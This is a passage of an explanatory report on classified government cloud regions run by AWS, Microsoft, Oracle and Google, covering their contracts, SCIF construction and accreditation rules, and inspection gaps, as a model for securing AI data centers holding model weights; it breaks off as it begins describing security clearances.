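# Classified government cloud regions as a model for securing AI data centers

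## What classified cloud regions are and who runs them

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company runs solely for work that the US government has classified Secret or Top Secret. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google supply classified cloud services to American defense and intelligence agencies. The machines run much of the same software as the companies' public clouds, but they have no connection to the internet. US citizens with security clearances operate them, and government officials must approve the buildings and the computer systems before any classified data goes in.

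Classified cloud regions are the most heavily guarded facilities that commercial cloud companies publicly acknowledge running. They may well have the best physical security that anyone can buy from a company today, though there is less public evidence for this than one might expect. The question matters outside the intelligence agencies because developers of frontier AI models keep their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) on servers in data centers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. If no commercial data center is better protected, classified regions are the obvious model for keeping those weights from foreign states.

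### Classification levels and the clouds that match them

Under Executive Order 13526, the United States classifies national security information at three levels by the harm its disclosure could do: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some information is further restricted to people admitted to a specific compartment or program, so even a Top Secret clearance is not enough to see it. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, while special access programs cover matters such as unusually sensitive weapons projects. Nuclear weapons design information is controlled separately, as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The government also protects some less sensitive information without classifying it, known as controlled unclassified information.

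A cloud company rents out computing on machines that many customers share, and it groups those machines into regions. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a region consists of several "availability zones". According to AWS's announcement of its second Top Secret region, each zone consists of discrete data centers with redundant power and networking, in separate facilities from the other zones, so that a customer's service can survive the loss of one zone. Guarding a region therefore means guarding many buildings. AWS has two Top Secret regions more than 1,000 miles apart, each with multiple zones.

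The companies also run government regions for unclassified data, including AWS GovCloud, Azure Government and Oracle's US Defense Cloud, whose names make them easy to confuse with classified regions. AWS assigns controlled unclassified information to GovCloud, along with national security systems that hold no classified data, and sends classified work to its Secret Region. In a datasheet, Oracle (2024) likewise distinguishes its government and defense clouds from its "National Security Regions" for Secret and Top Secret work. Customers can reach GovCloud over the internet, but Oracle's classified regions connect only to networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet, which carries Secret traffic, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret traffic. This separation is usually called an air gap, meaning that there is no network connection to the internet or to other less trusted networks.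 Air-gapped machines can still be connected to classified networks, which have many users.

A classified region usually offers fewer services than an unclassified one. At one point AWS had 71 services authorized for GovCloud and 37 for the Secret Region. Microsoft opened its Top Secret regions with a little over 60. Oracle, however, claims full parity with its commercial regions.

Three sets of rules come up in nearly every description of these clouds:

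- **ICD 503** is a directive from the Director of National Intelligence on information systems. It governs how agencies manage the risk of running a system and how an official decides to accept that risk, a decision that takes the form of an authorization to operate.
- **ICD 705** is the directive on buildings. With its technical standards, it governs how to construct and accredit a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), the kind of room or building in which SCI must stay.
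- **Impact Level 6 (IL6)** is the Defense Department's authorization level for cloud services that hold Secret data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants a provisional authorization, on which military customers can then rely when they authorize their own systems.

Of ICD 503, ICD 705 and IL6, only ICD 705 is mainly about physical protection. A company can truthfully advertise that it meets the other two while telling the public almost nothing about its walls, doors and guards.

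### From one CIA contract to several

The arrangement began in June 2012, when the CIA asked for bids on a single ten-year contract called Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S. According to Midpage's *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. United States*, a summary of the later court case, the CIA chose AWS over IBM on February 14, 2013, despite AWS's higher evaluated price, because it rated AWS better on nearly every other factor. IBM protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears federal contract disputes. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (June 2013), GAO sided with IBM, partly because of how the CIA had compared prices, and recommended new negotiations. Amazon then went to court. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found it unnecessary to reopen the competition, reasoning that IBM had no chance of winning and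 so had not been harmed.

CRN's *Amazon Files Court Complaint Over CIA Cloud Contract*, citing GAO, describes what the CIA bought as a version of Amazon's existing public cloud that would run on the CIA's own premises. AWS opened its first Top Secret region, Top Secret-East, in 2014. If that region was built on CIA premises, as planned in 2013, then the CIA rather than Amazon provided some of the protection around the first "commercial" Top Secret cloud. That would make the region harder to use as evidence of what a company can do by itself.

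Three years later AWS added a region for Secret work, which intelligence agencies could use through C2S and other parts of government could use through their own contracts. John Edwards, then the CIA's chief information officer, expected it to do for Secret work what C2S had done for Top Secret work.

The CIA ended its dependence on one supplier in November 2020 with a successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise, or C2E. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) names the winners as AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, which would compete for individual orders over 15 years. The CIA would not name them. C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020) reports that AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle confirmed their awards to the trade press, but an AWS spokesperson declined to confirm its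 award to Bloomberg Government for *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

The Pentagon reached the same arrangement after cancelling an earlier contract. It awarded that contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), to Microsoft alone in 2019. Amazon and Oracle challenged it, and the Pentagon cancelled it, saying that after the delays it no longer met the department's needs, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft*. In December 2022 the department awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022), from the Pentagon's own news service. The new contract covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data, according to *Pentagon cloud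 contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022).

A company can win a place on one of these contracts before it runs a classified region, because the contracts let agencies place orders, while accreditation is a separate process with its own timetable. When the CIA awarded C2E, AWS was still the only cloud infrastructure company with all the classifications the work required. Google joined JWCC in 2022 and announced its first Top Secret authorization in 2024.

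### What each provider runs

Most public descriptions of classified regions come from the companies that sell them. The government publishes little about individual sites, and trade reporting often adds nothing to the company's announcement. ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region*, for instance, closely follows Amazon's own blog post. Trade reports sometimes introduce mistakes. When the Secret Region opened, AWSInsider (2017) described it as certified for Top Secret workloads, but AWS had announced a limit of Secret. AWS had also written that the region "will be assessed and accredited" under ICD 503, so it opened before it had all its approvals.

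AWS now has four classified regions, two Secret and two Top Secret. The Secret Region had IL6 authorization from its launch in November 2017, as AWS later told defense customers. AWS (2025) announced a western counterpart, Secret-West, on October 22, 2025. On its current product page, AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation" for the Top Secret cloud and 24-hour support from cleared US citizens.

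Microsoft has three regions for Secret work, which it says are more than 500 miles apart, and an undisclosed number for Top Secret. In announcing both Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret, Microsoft cites ICD 705 for the facilities and ICD 503 for the systems. Oracle also says its regions are in ICD 705 facilities. AWS cites ICD 503 for its Top Secret regions and both ICD 503 and IL6 for Secret-West, but it does not mention ICD 705 by name in those announcements. Amazon's Top Secret buildings are very unlikely to fall short of the standard, since SCI may not be kept in an unaccredited room. Still, AWS is the largest and oldest of these clouds, and there is less public evidence about its buildings than about its rivals'.

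Oracle (2022) announced a Defense Department authorization to host Top Secret/SCI and special access work, initially for the Air Force. For Secret work, the same announcement describes the regions as "engineered to host" IL6 missions, and the 2024 datasheet refers to controls that meet or exceed the IL6 requirements, but neither phrase claims an IL6 authorization.

Google instead offers Google Distributed Cloud, a self-contained system of hardware and software that works without any link to Google. In 2024, Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that the system had obtained authorization for Top Secret and Secret work in the intelligence agencies and for Top Secret work in the Defense Department. It received IL6 authorization on May 28, 2025. According to Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, the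 system can run in Google's own data centers or in forward locations, and a smaller, portable version comes in a rugged case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. In India, the telephone company Bharti Airtel offers the same underlying platform to defense and government customers. According to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, Airtel's staff manage each installation on site, with no connection back to Google Cloud.

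This difference determines who is responsible for physical security. When AWS opens a classified region, the company is responsible for guarding the buildings. When an agency installs Google's system in its own facility, the agency provides the fences and guards, which may be better or worse than what Google would have built. An authorization for the product is therefore weak evidence of how secure any particular site is. Palmer also reports that Google's Gemini models are available at IL6 and Top Secret, so at least one frontier developer already places commercial models in these environments.

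| Provider | Region or product | Level | Date | Authorizations and standards cited | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Top Secret-East | Top Secret | 2014 | ICD 503 | AWS, AWS |
| Amazon | Secret Region (now Secret-East) | Secret | November 2017 | IL6; ICD 503 assessment planned at launch | AWS, AWS |
| Amazon | Top Secret-West | Top Secret | 2021 | ICD 503 | AWS |
| Amazon | Secret-West | Secret | October 2025 | ICD 503, IL6 | AWS |
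| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret (three regions) | Secret | Before the Top Secret regions | ICD 503, IL6; ICD 705 facilities | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | 2021 | ICD 503; ICD 705 facilities | Microsoft |
| Oracle | National Security Regions | Secret, Top Secret, SCI, special access | Top Secret/SCI authorization February 2022 | Defense Department authorization to operate; company cites ICD 503, ICD 705 and IL6 standards | Oracle, Oracle |
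| Google | Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Secret, Top Secret | Top Secret 2024; IL6 May 2025 | Intelligence and defense authorizations; IL6 | Palmer, Palmer |

Some of Amazon's classified hardware also sits outside large guarded buildings. Anduril, a defense technology company, puts racks of AWS equipment into transportable shelters that two people without special training can set up in under ten minutes. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026), the system supports classifications up to SCI, and Anduril claims accreditation for the shelter platform itself. Soldiers in the field presumably provide much of the shelters' security. So the claim about an upper limit makes sense only for the fixed regions, and "accredited for Top Secret" is too loose to identify those regions.

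### New customers and a new entrant in 2026

For most of their history these regions served government agencies, and defense contractors with classified programs generally built and maintained their own computer rooms. On June 30, 2026, AWS opened its Secret cloud to contractors' own classified workloads under the name AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. AWS offers the service in its Secret-East region, and Northrop Grumman is the first user. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at cleared companies, applies the same compliance framework here as it does to contractors' own classified systems. Once DCSA approves, the contractor connects to the region over a private line from its existing secure facility.

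Dave Levy, who heads AWS's public sector business, told reporters that contractors can set up a classified environment in days instead of months (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, 2026). He also said each company gets "their own tenancy" within the Secret region (MeriTalk, *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*). This means contractors share the region with the military and rely on the cloud's internal separation to keep their data apart. They also connect more buildings and people to the region, which makes it more useful but gives spies more possible ways in.

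On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data in collaboration with AWS. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment with an enterprise authorization for such data. It will link the agency's scattered laboratories, plants and sites, and host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science. Because the announcement comes from a government customer, it is better evidence than a sales page that an agency with very sensitive secrets trusts the arrangement. The announcement doesn't give the location of the machines or the security standard for the buildings.

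AWS plans to add 1.3 gigawatts of AI computing capacity for the government, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. That figure covers GovCloud as well as the Secret and Top Secret regions, so it doesn't show how much of the new capacity will be air-gapped. Knowing that amount would help determine whether classified buildings can hold enough computing for frontier AI development.

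A fifth company may soon join the four. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest AI developers, announced on July 30, 2026 that it would work with the defense contractor Leidos to run its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies. CoreWeave would provide the AI cloud, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). This is still a plan. If it works, it will be a closer precedent for an AI company than Amazon's regions are, because it would show a specialist in AI computing getting classified-grade security from a partner instead of spending a decade building its own.

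### Allied governments

Other countries are buying similar services. Australia's government announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies. In the United Kingdom, ITPro has reported a deal under which GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, the main intelligence and security agencies, would use AWS for data analysis and AI. It is unclear from that report whether Britain has an equivalent of the American regions, with separate buildings and their own accreditation.

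In July 2026, Japan had yet to choose a supplier for its air-gapped government cloud. *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Oracle had pulled ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though Japan could still divide the work among several companies. The pressure to build the cloud comes partly from the United States, which wants Japan better defended against Chinese hacking before sharing more secrets with it.

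NATO, by contrast, allows its least sensitive classified material to be held in ordinary commercial data centers with no air gap. In September 2026 AWS won approval to hold data marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest classification level, after an assessment by Spain's national cryptographic center. ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* notes that members may use any AWS region in a member country.

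## How the buildings are constructed, accredited and inspected

Microsoft and Oracle cite *ICD 705*, a short directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), for their classified data centers. It bars anyone from storing, processing or discussing sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in a facility that the government has not accredited, and it leaves measurements to other documents. ODNI's longer *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, states that the enclosure is meant to keep intruders out or at least expose them, and to prevent outsiders from seeing, overhearing or electronically picking up what goes on inside.

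The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) lists the dimensions of walls, bars and bolts in a technical specification that it updates every few years. Version 1.5 is the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), and the current version, 1.5.1, is the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* (July 2021). Version 1.5.1 still applies while NCSC works on a replacement, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), advice to defense contractors from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

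Only SCI has to be handled in a SCIF. Much other classified defense work goes in what the Pentagon calls an open storage area, which has reinforced walls, heavy doors and alarms. A SCIF adds more protection, mainly against stray radio signals, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Microsoft nonetheless cites the SCIF standard, ICD 705, for its Secret regions as well as its Top Secret ones. The SCIF rules are therefore the best public guide to the minimum requirements for a Top Secret region, but a less certain guide for a Secret one.

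A SCIF can be a data center and can fill a floor or an entire building, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. But much of the specification is about offices, paper and conversation, and parts of it are awkward to apply to a hall full of running servers.

### The fence, the guards and the outer wall

Security in depth is the official term for layers around a secure space that make it likelier that someone will notice an intruder before he gets there. It is mandatory for SCIFs abroad and optional in the United States. To claim it, a site needs at least one layer from a list in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*:

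- a military base, or a government, embassy or contractor compound, with a dedicated response force of US persons
- a building with its own access controls and alarms
- alarmed and controlled offices around the SCIF
- a fenced compound with a controlled gate for vehicles or pedestrians

The accrediting official can also approve other arrangements.

A large commercial data center campus usually has a fence and a gate already, so a cloud company can probably qualify without building anything new. The official can then accept lighter construction and a slower guard response. When a company advertises many layers of security, the outer layers may therefore be there in place of stronger inner ones.

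The requirements also depend on how the site stores SCI. In closed storage, staff lock all SCI in government-approved safes when they are not using it. In open storage, SCI can stay out inside the room. A server hall almost has to use open storage, because staff can't lock running racks in safes. For SCIFs in the United States, the specification pairs storage, walls and guards as follows.

| Storage | Suggested wall | Guards must respond within |
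|---|---|---|
| Closed | Wall A: three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum wallboard on studs, with sound insulation | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Open, without security in depth | Wall B, which adds steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches, or Wall C, which adds half-inch plywood | 5 minutes |

For many overseas SCIFs, NCSC calls for five minutes of resistance to forced entry and refers builders to Walls B and C to achieve it. This matches the specification's five-minute figure for guard response. If a burglar sets off an alarm when he starts cutting, guards who arrive within five minutes should reach him before he gets through the wall.

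Wall A's three sheets of wallboard will not hold up someone with a saw for the 15 minutes guards may take to arrive, so the site depends on somebody noticing the intruder earlier, at the fence or in the outer building. Yet a fence with a controlled gate is enough to qualify, and that entry in the list does not mention sensors or patrols. The published minimum for a data hall on a fenced American campus is therefore wallboard, an alarm and guards within 15 minutes. Accrediting officials can demand more, and some probably do for a building that holds the data of several intelligence agencies.

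Actual data centers are probably sturdier than required, since many have concrete shells. Builders can count existing brick, concrete or cinderblock walls toward the requirement if they are at least as strong as the specified walls. The specification also describes a vault with a government-approved door and walls, floor and ceiling of concrete at least eight inches thick, reinforced with steel rods every six inches. Where concrete is impractical, builders can line the room with quarter-inch steel plate. Open storage of SCI requires a vault in the most threatened locations abroad, but not in the United States.

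### The enclosure and its openings

The perimeter of a SCIF includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls. Under ICS 705-1, builders must join all of them solidly and may not anchor the walls to a raised floor or a false ceiling. Data halls often have a raised floor with cables or cooling air underneath, and someone could crawl under a wall that stopped there. The walls therefore have to run from the true floor to the true ceiling, and builders have to finish and paint their full height. ODNI also wants any unauthorized hole to leave visible evidence, even in parts of the wall that staff rarely see. The paint presumably helps, since a patch is easier to spot on a finished surface.

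The rules cover doors in more detail than any other part of a SCIF. A SCIF may have only one main entrance, with a high-security combination lock and deadbolt that meet federal specifications. Staff can enter during the day with a badge plus a PIN or fingerprint, but electronic access alone is not enough to secure the entrance when the room is empty. Doors are solid wood or steel, 1¾ inches thick, and any hinge pins within reach from outside must be fixed so that nobody can lift the door off. Emergency exits are alarmed at all times and sound a local alarm when opened. In a data center, the loading bay is more likely to be the weak point, because racks arrive on pallets. The rules allow roll-up doors of 18-gauge steel (about a twentieth of an inch thick), bolted from the inside on both sides and connected to the alarm.

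All of this is for outsiders. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman behind the 2023 leak of classified documents, already had legitimate access.

Ventilation openings are harder to secure than windows, which a data center doesn't need. Any duct or vent through the perimeter with an opening of more than 96 square inches (8 by 12 inches, for instance) needs permanent bars or grilles, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. The bars must be steel at least half an inch thick, welded into a six-inch grid. Builders must also install a hatch so that inspectors can check that the bars are still there. An office needs a few such openings, but a server hall cooled with outside air needs far larger ones, and inspectors must check each one because an intruder could get in through it.

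Chilled water avoids most of this, since it needs only pipes. But metal pipes can carry electronic signals out of the room, so a specialist may ask for grounding or for a non-conducting section where the pipe crosses the wall. Electrical lines should enter a SCIF at a single point, which leaves only one place to protect and inspect. This conflicts with how data centers normally bring in power, which is by separate routes so that one failure cannot stop the machines. The specification uses "should" rather than "shall", so an official can allow two entrances, but someone then has to secure both.

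Pipes and cables that serve other areas may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves some mitigation. A company that puts a classified hall in the same building as commercial ones therefore cannot run a shared cooling loop or fiber route through all of them without that approval. The company also has to decide where to put the SCIF's perimeter. Enclosing only the server hall lets ordinary technicians service the chillers and generators outside it, but requires many holes in the wall. Enclosing the entire building requires fewer holes, but puts all that machinery and everyone who maintains it inside the SCIF.

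### Alarms, sound and stray signals

The alarm system must detect attempted and actual entry. ODNI's standard requires it to meet UL 2050, a private-sector standard for alarm systems at sites with classified material. Contractors must keep a current UL 2050 certificate, so an outside body checks at least the alarms in their SCIFs. According to the change history kept by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the 2012 revision replaced the requirement for encryption certified under a federal standard (FIPS 140-2) because commercial alarm systems could not meet it. The 2015 revision added requirements for high-security door switches and a record of who disarmed the system.

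Much of an office SCIF's design, including the insulation in Wall A and the sealant along its edges, is meant to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. This sound protection matters much less in a data hall, because technicians can go elsewhere to talk. If the accrediting official designates the hall a non-discussion area, its doors do not need an acoustic rating.

Computers, screens and cables give off unintended signals as they work, and someone who intercepts and analyzes those signals may recover the data. TEMPEST is the government's name for the standards and measures against this leakage. The usual defenses include shielding rooms and equipment, filtering cables, and keeping wires that carry classified data away from other wires and from pipes, according to WBDG, an online library of guidance on federal buildings. TEMPEST also covers sound and vibration. For example, a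 smartphone's motion sensor can record what someone types on a keyboard, which is another reason to keep phones out.

A government specialist, known as a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends countermeasures. The specialist directs builders to install radio shielding when signals would otherwise be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area in which a spy could not operate a receiver unnoticed. Under federal regulations, agency heads decide based on risk whether they need TEMPEST measures at all (Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security* (2010)), so some accredited rooms may have no shielding. Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, therefore overstates the protection in describing a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) and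 as immune to the most sophisticated eavesdropping.

The In Compliance article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* describes growing confusion in the industry over what performance a SCIF needs, with designers mostly citing two specifications, ICD 705 and the National Security Agency's NSA 94-106. The choice matters early because, ODNI warns, adding shielding to a finished building costs significantly more than including it from the start.

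A hall in the middle of a large site that the company controls needs less shielding than one beside a public road or another tenant, because signals weaken with distance. According to WBDG, noise also helps to mask signals. Thousands of similar machines running at once produce plenty of it, but it would be unwise to rely on that without measurements. Radio transmitters may not enter a SCIF until a specialist has judged the risk to be low and the accrediting official has approved them, and any unclassified communications system needs a similar review. A data center hall contains many more devices than an office, and those needing review could include wireless sensors and the network that controls the cooling.

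The specification also has rules for separating compartmented programs inside one SCIF. In the strictest kind of area, which can store material that needs tight accounting, everyone with free access must be briefed on every compartment in the room. A small office can manage this, but in a cloud region, data from many programs may sit on the same racks, and briefing every technician on all of them would defeat the purpose of compartments. The providers presumably rely on encryption and software separation instead, in which case the physical rules no longer keep the programs separate.

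### How a building gets accredited

Planning for any SCIF must begin with sponsorship by an accrediting official. A cloud company can build the same walls without a sponsor, but it can't get them accredited.

The official and a site security manager then assess the threats to the site, including who occupies the neighboring buildings. They use the results to choose the site's security measures, ideally before anyone draws up construction plans or orders materials. The manager writes a construction security plan, which the official must approve before the building contract is awarded. The plan covers who may enter the site, how to protect the drawings and how to handle workers who are not American. Drawings that identify a SCIF may not be put on unprotected computer systems or on the internet without encryption.

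US companies must do the work using "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some others, such as refugees. The 2021 specification states a preference for citizens, and the official must arrange safeguards if the project uses anyone else. At a March meeting between officials and representatives of cleared companies, one industry member recalled an official saying in 2025 that a citizens-only rule was under consideration, according to the National Archives' *NISPPAC Public Meeting Transcript* (2026). ODNI's representative was not aware of it and promised to find out.

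For buildings in the United States, the rules do not require construction workers to have security clearances. The site "may" use measures such as identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. Workers who enter a SCIF already in operation, for instance to renovate it, need a clearance or a cleared escort unless a barrier separates them from the classified area.

ODNI's construction rules are much stricter outside the United States. If an overseas project uses uncleared workers, specially trained construction surveillance technicians must watch them, which ODNI does not require for domestic projects. People with at least a Secret clearance do the finishing work that closes up the walls, unless the project uses escorts or other safeguards. The overseas section of the rules also requires the security plan to set out how to buy, ship, store and inspect building materials so that nobody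 can tamper with them on the way.

Construction precautions are stricter overseas, probably because foreign governments have far more opportunity to get at a building site in their own country. Lighter precautions are sensible for most American offices, but a cloud region is a more valuable target. A device hidden in its structure would have plenty of electricity and might stay there for the life of the building. An accrediting official can impose the overseas precautions at home, but it is not publicly known whether any official did so for Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle.

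During construction, the site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports violations to the accrediting official within three business days. After construction, the official reviews the paperwork, including detailed checklists for the facility and for TEMPEST, and decides whether to accredit it. Prefabricated rooms are not exempt, and the specification warns buyers that manufacturers' claims of ready-made compliance may be inaccurate. Anduril's claim that its transportable shelter is accredited therefore warrants caution. Even if a shelter passes in one place, an official must still approve how and where a customer uses it.

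If a site departs from the standard design, the official can accept a *mitigation* (an alternative method that protects at least as well) and document the decision. If nothing equivalent is possible, the head of the agency or a designee must grant a *waiver*. The request has to state the remaining risk, the alternatives that were not good enough and when the site expects to comply. An agency also needs a waiver to exceed the standard. This rule restrains costs, and it probably also stops agencies from adding their own requirements and then refusing to use one another's rooms.

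ODNI wrote the rules largely to avoid such refusals. Once one intelligence agency has accredited a SCIF without waivers, all the others must accept it (Federation of American Scientists, *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities*, 2010). SAME's *Overview of ICD/ICS 705* (2024), a presentation for military engineers, gives reciprocity across 17 intelligence organizations as the purpose of the technical specification. A shared cloud depends on this arrangement, because a region would be much less useful if each customer had to inspect the building for itself. But the acceptance applies only to the type of use that the official approved. A SCIF accredited for closed storage does not automatically qualify for open storage, so a company could not fill an existing office SCIF with servers and keep the old approval.

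At the March 2026 meeting, Christopher Stolkey, speaking for industry, said that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield puts planning, construction and accreditation together at 12 to 24 months or longer. Both figures are for contractors' SCIFs in general, most of which are much smaller than a data center.

### Older buildings and a delayed update

An accredited building may not meet the current standard. When ODNI introduced ICD 705 in 2010, it let existing SCIFs continue under the rules of their last accreditation until they were due for reaccreditation. Every commercial classified region opened after that date, so a purpose-built one should have met ICD 705 from the start. AWS's first Top Secret region opened in 2014, when version 1.2 of the specification was current. If AWS put it in an older CIA building, parts of that building may have kept their earlier approval.

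In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence tried to end these exceptions. According to Fisher, a memorandum gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, on the grounds that China, Russia and others had become much better at intercepting signals and getting around security systems. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) called the accompanying overhaul the largest since 2010 and said it was mainly aimed at radio-frequency and electromagnetic spying.

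The government has since eased its timetable. On May 4, 2026, NCSC issued a memo rescinding the requirement for compliance plans with dated milestones, which contractors had used to prepare for 2028. Cushman & Wakefield still expects a stricter standard and advises contractors to keep building in the meantime. As a property firm, it has an interest in giving that advice, but NCSC has also said that a revision is coming and that existing accreditations will not exempt anyone from it. Fisher, writing in July, still described the 2028 deadline without mentioning the May memo, which suggests that even people who run such facilities may not know which rules will apply to them.

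The dispute is mostly about TEMPEST. Stolkey complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was heading toward rating everything as high, which would force companies to tear out and rebuild walls. He also suspected that most security chiefs, given an extra million dollars, would spend it on protecting against insiders, cyberattacks and supply chain compromises before electronic leakage. Companies pay for the walls, so they have a financial reason to object, and they do not see the classified intelligence on what foreign services can intercept. But Stolkey's ranking seems right to me for data centers, where one corrupt administrator or compromised update could expose far more data than a receiver outside the fence.

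### The building and the computers need separate approvals

The government approves buildings and the computer systems inside them separately, because good physical security does not ensure that the computers are well configured, or vice versa. ICD 705 accreditation covers only the room, while ICD 503 and IL6 authorizations cover only the system. A customer that installs Google's authorized system in its own facility, for example, still has to get the room approved.

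The two approvals take very different amounts of time. DCSA takes an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a contractor's classified computer system, according to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). It supports about 4,550 such systems, which are usually far simpler than a cloud region, so the 64-day average is only a rough guide. Still, a company that wants to add classified computing quickly is likely to wait longer for the building than for authorization to run the computers.

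Rules for computers already in use are also easier to change than rules for buildings. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the interagency Committee on National Security Systems can direct an agency to take any lawful action on a system's operation to protect it from a threat. An agency can often carry out such an order by changing settings or disconnecting equipment, whereas a new way of listening through walls would require rebuilding the walls.

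### Where inspection falls short

The original text of ODNI's *ICD 705* called for a central inventory of all SCIFs, with agencies reporting changes within 30 days. Waivers are supposed to go into the same system, so in principle someone in the intelligence community can look up every accredited room and see which ones fall short of the standard. In the 2015 revision of the specification, NCSC transferred responsibility for inspecting the buildings from the heads of agencies to accrediting officials or people they designate. This was probably realistic, since agency heads would not have inspected the buildings themselves. But the official who approved a facility may now also decide, years later, whether it is still good enough. NCSC added language on sweeps for hidden listening devices to the inspection rules in version 1.5.

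Construction has a similar weakness. The site security manager writes the security plan, carries it out and inspects the project against it. The accrediting official supervises, but learns of violations mainly from the manager, whose own plan failed to prevent them. This arrangement saves money and is tolerable for an office, but a large data center has hundreds of workers on site and many miles of cable, so a second inspector who reports directly to the government would be worth the expense.

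Much of the public criticism of the system comes from the companies it regulates, which complain mostly about inconsistency. Stolkey told the March meeting that government customers interpret the requirements differently and do not reliably accept one another's accreditations, which is the problem ICD 705 was meant to solve. Industry had also given DCSA a list of cases in which its regional offices handled the same matter differently. DCSA replied that it would make the process consistent but could not promise identical outcomes, because its decisions depend on risk. This is defensible, but it means that two buildings with the same approval may have different protection.

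INSA, an association of intelligence agencies' contractors and professionals, reports that agencies have been reviewing older accreditations without clearly telling companies what the new requirements are. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, has criticized agencies for adding expensive security without the risk assessment that ICD 705 calls for. It wants the Director of National Intelligence to supervise agencies more closely, to stop each one from running its SCIFs as it sees fit. Neither group gives evidence that a spy has exploited an inconsistent inspection. Their complaints are better evidence of waste and delay than of poor security, though officials who disagree about what the rules mean will probably miss some real faults too.

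For ordinary classified material, the government is returning some of the checking to industry. Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to get permission to approve their own open storage areas, according to minutes from the National Archives. This does not apply to SCIFs. It could, however, affect the sites where customers access the Secret cloud, because contractors now connect to AWS's Secret region from their own secure facilities, and the region's security does little for a customer whose own room is poorly secured.

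### What outsiders cannot find out

The cloud companies' public announcements described above omit facts needed to judge how strong a particular building is, such as whether it relies on security in depth, how quickly guards must arrive, whether the walls have shielding, and whether an agency head has granted any waivers. The government knows these things, and some of them should stay secret. The link between a threat level and a particular SCIF's location is normally classified, and knowing the guards' response time would help an intruder. Other facts seem harmless to disclose, such as that a region has no waivers or that uncleared workers never entered the site during construction.

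"Built to ICD 705" could describe either a concrete hall with full shielding and guards five minutes away, or an unshielded wallboard room inside a fence, with guards who have 15 minutes to arrive.

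## Who may enter and operate the machines

Walls and alarms offer little protection against the people a cloud company employs to run a classified region. These operators restart servers, replace parts and read logs, and some may be able to copy customers' data. The government's main safeguard against them is the security clearance, an official judgment that someone can be trusted with classified information up to a certain level. All operators need a clearance, unlike the workers who build a SCIF in the United States.

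### How an employee gets a clearance

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own; an employer with government approval for classified work has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The applicant fills in a questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant.

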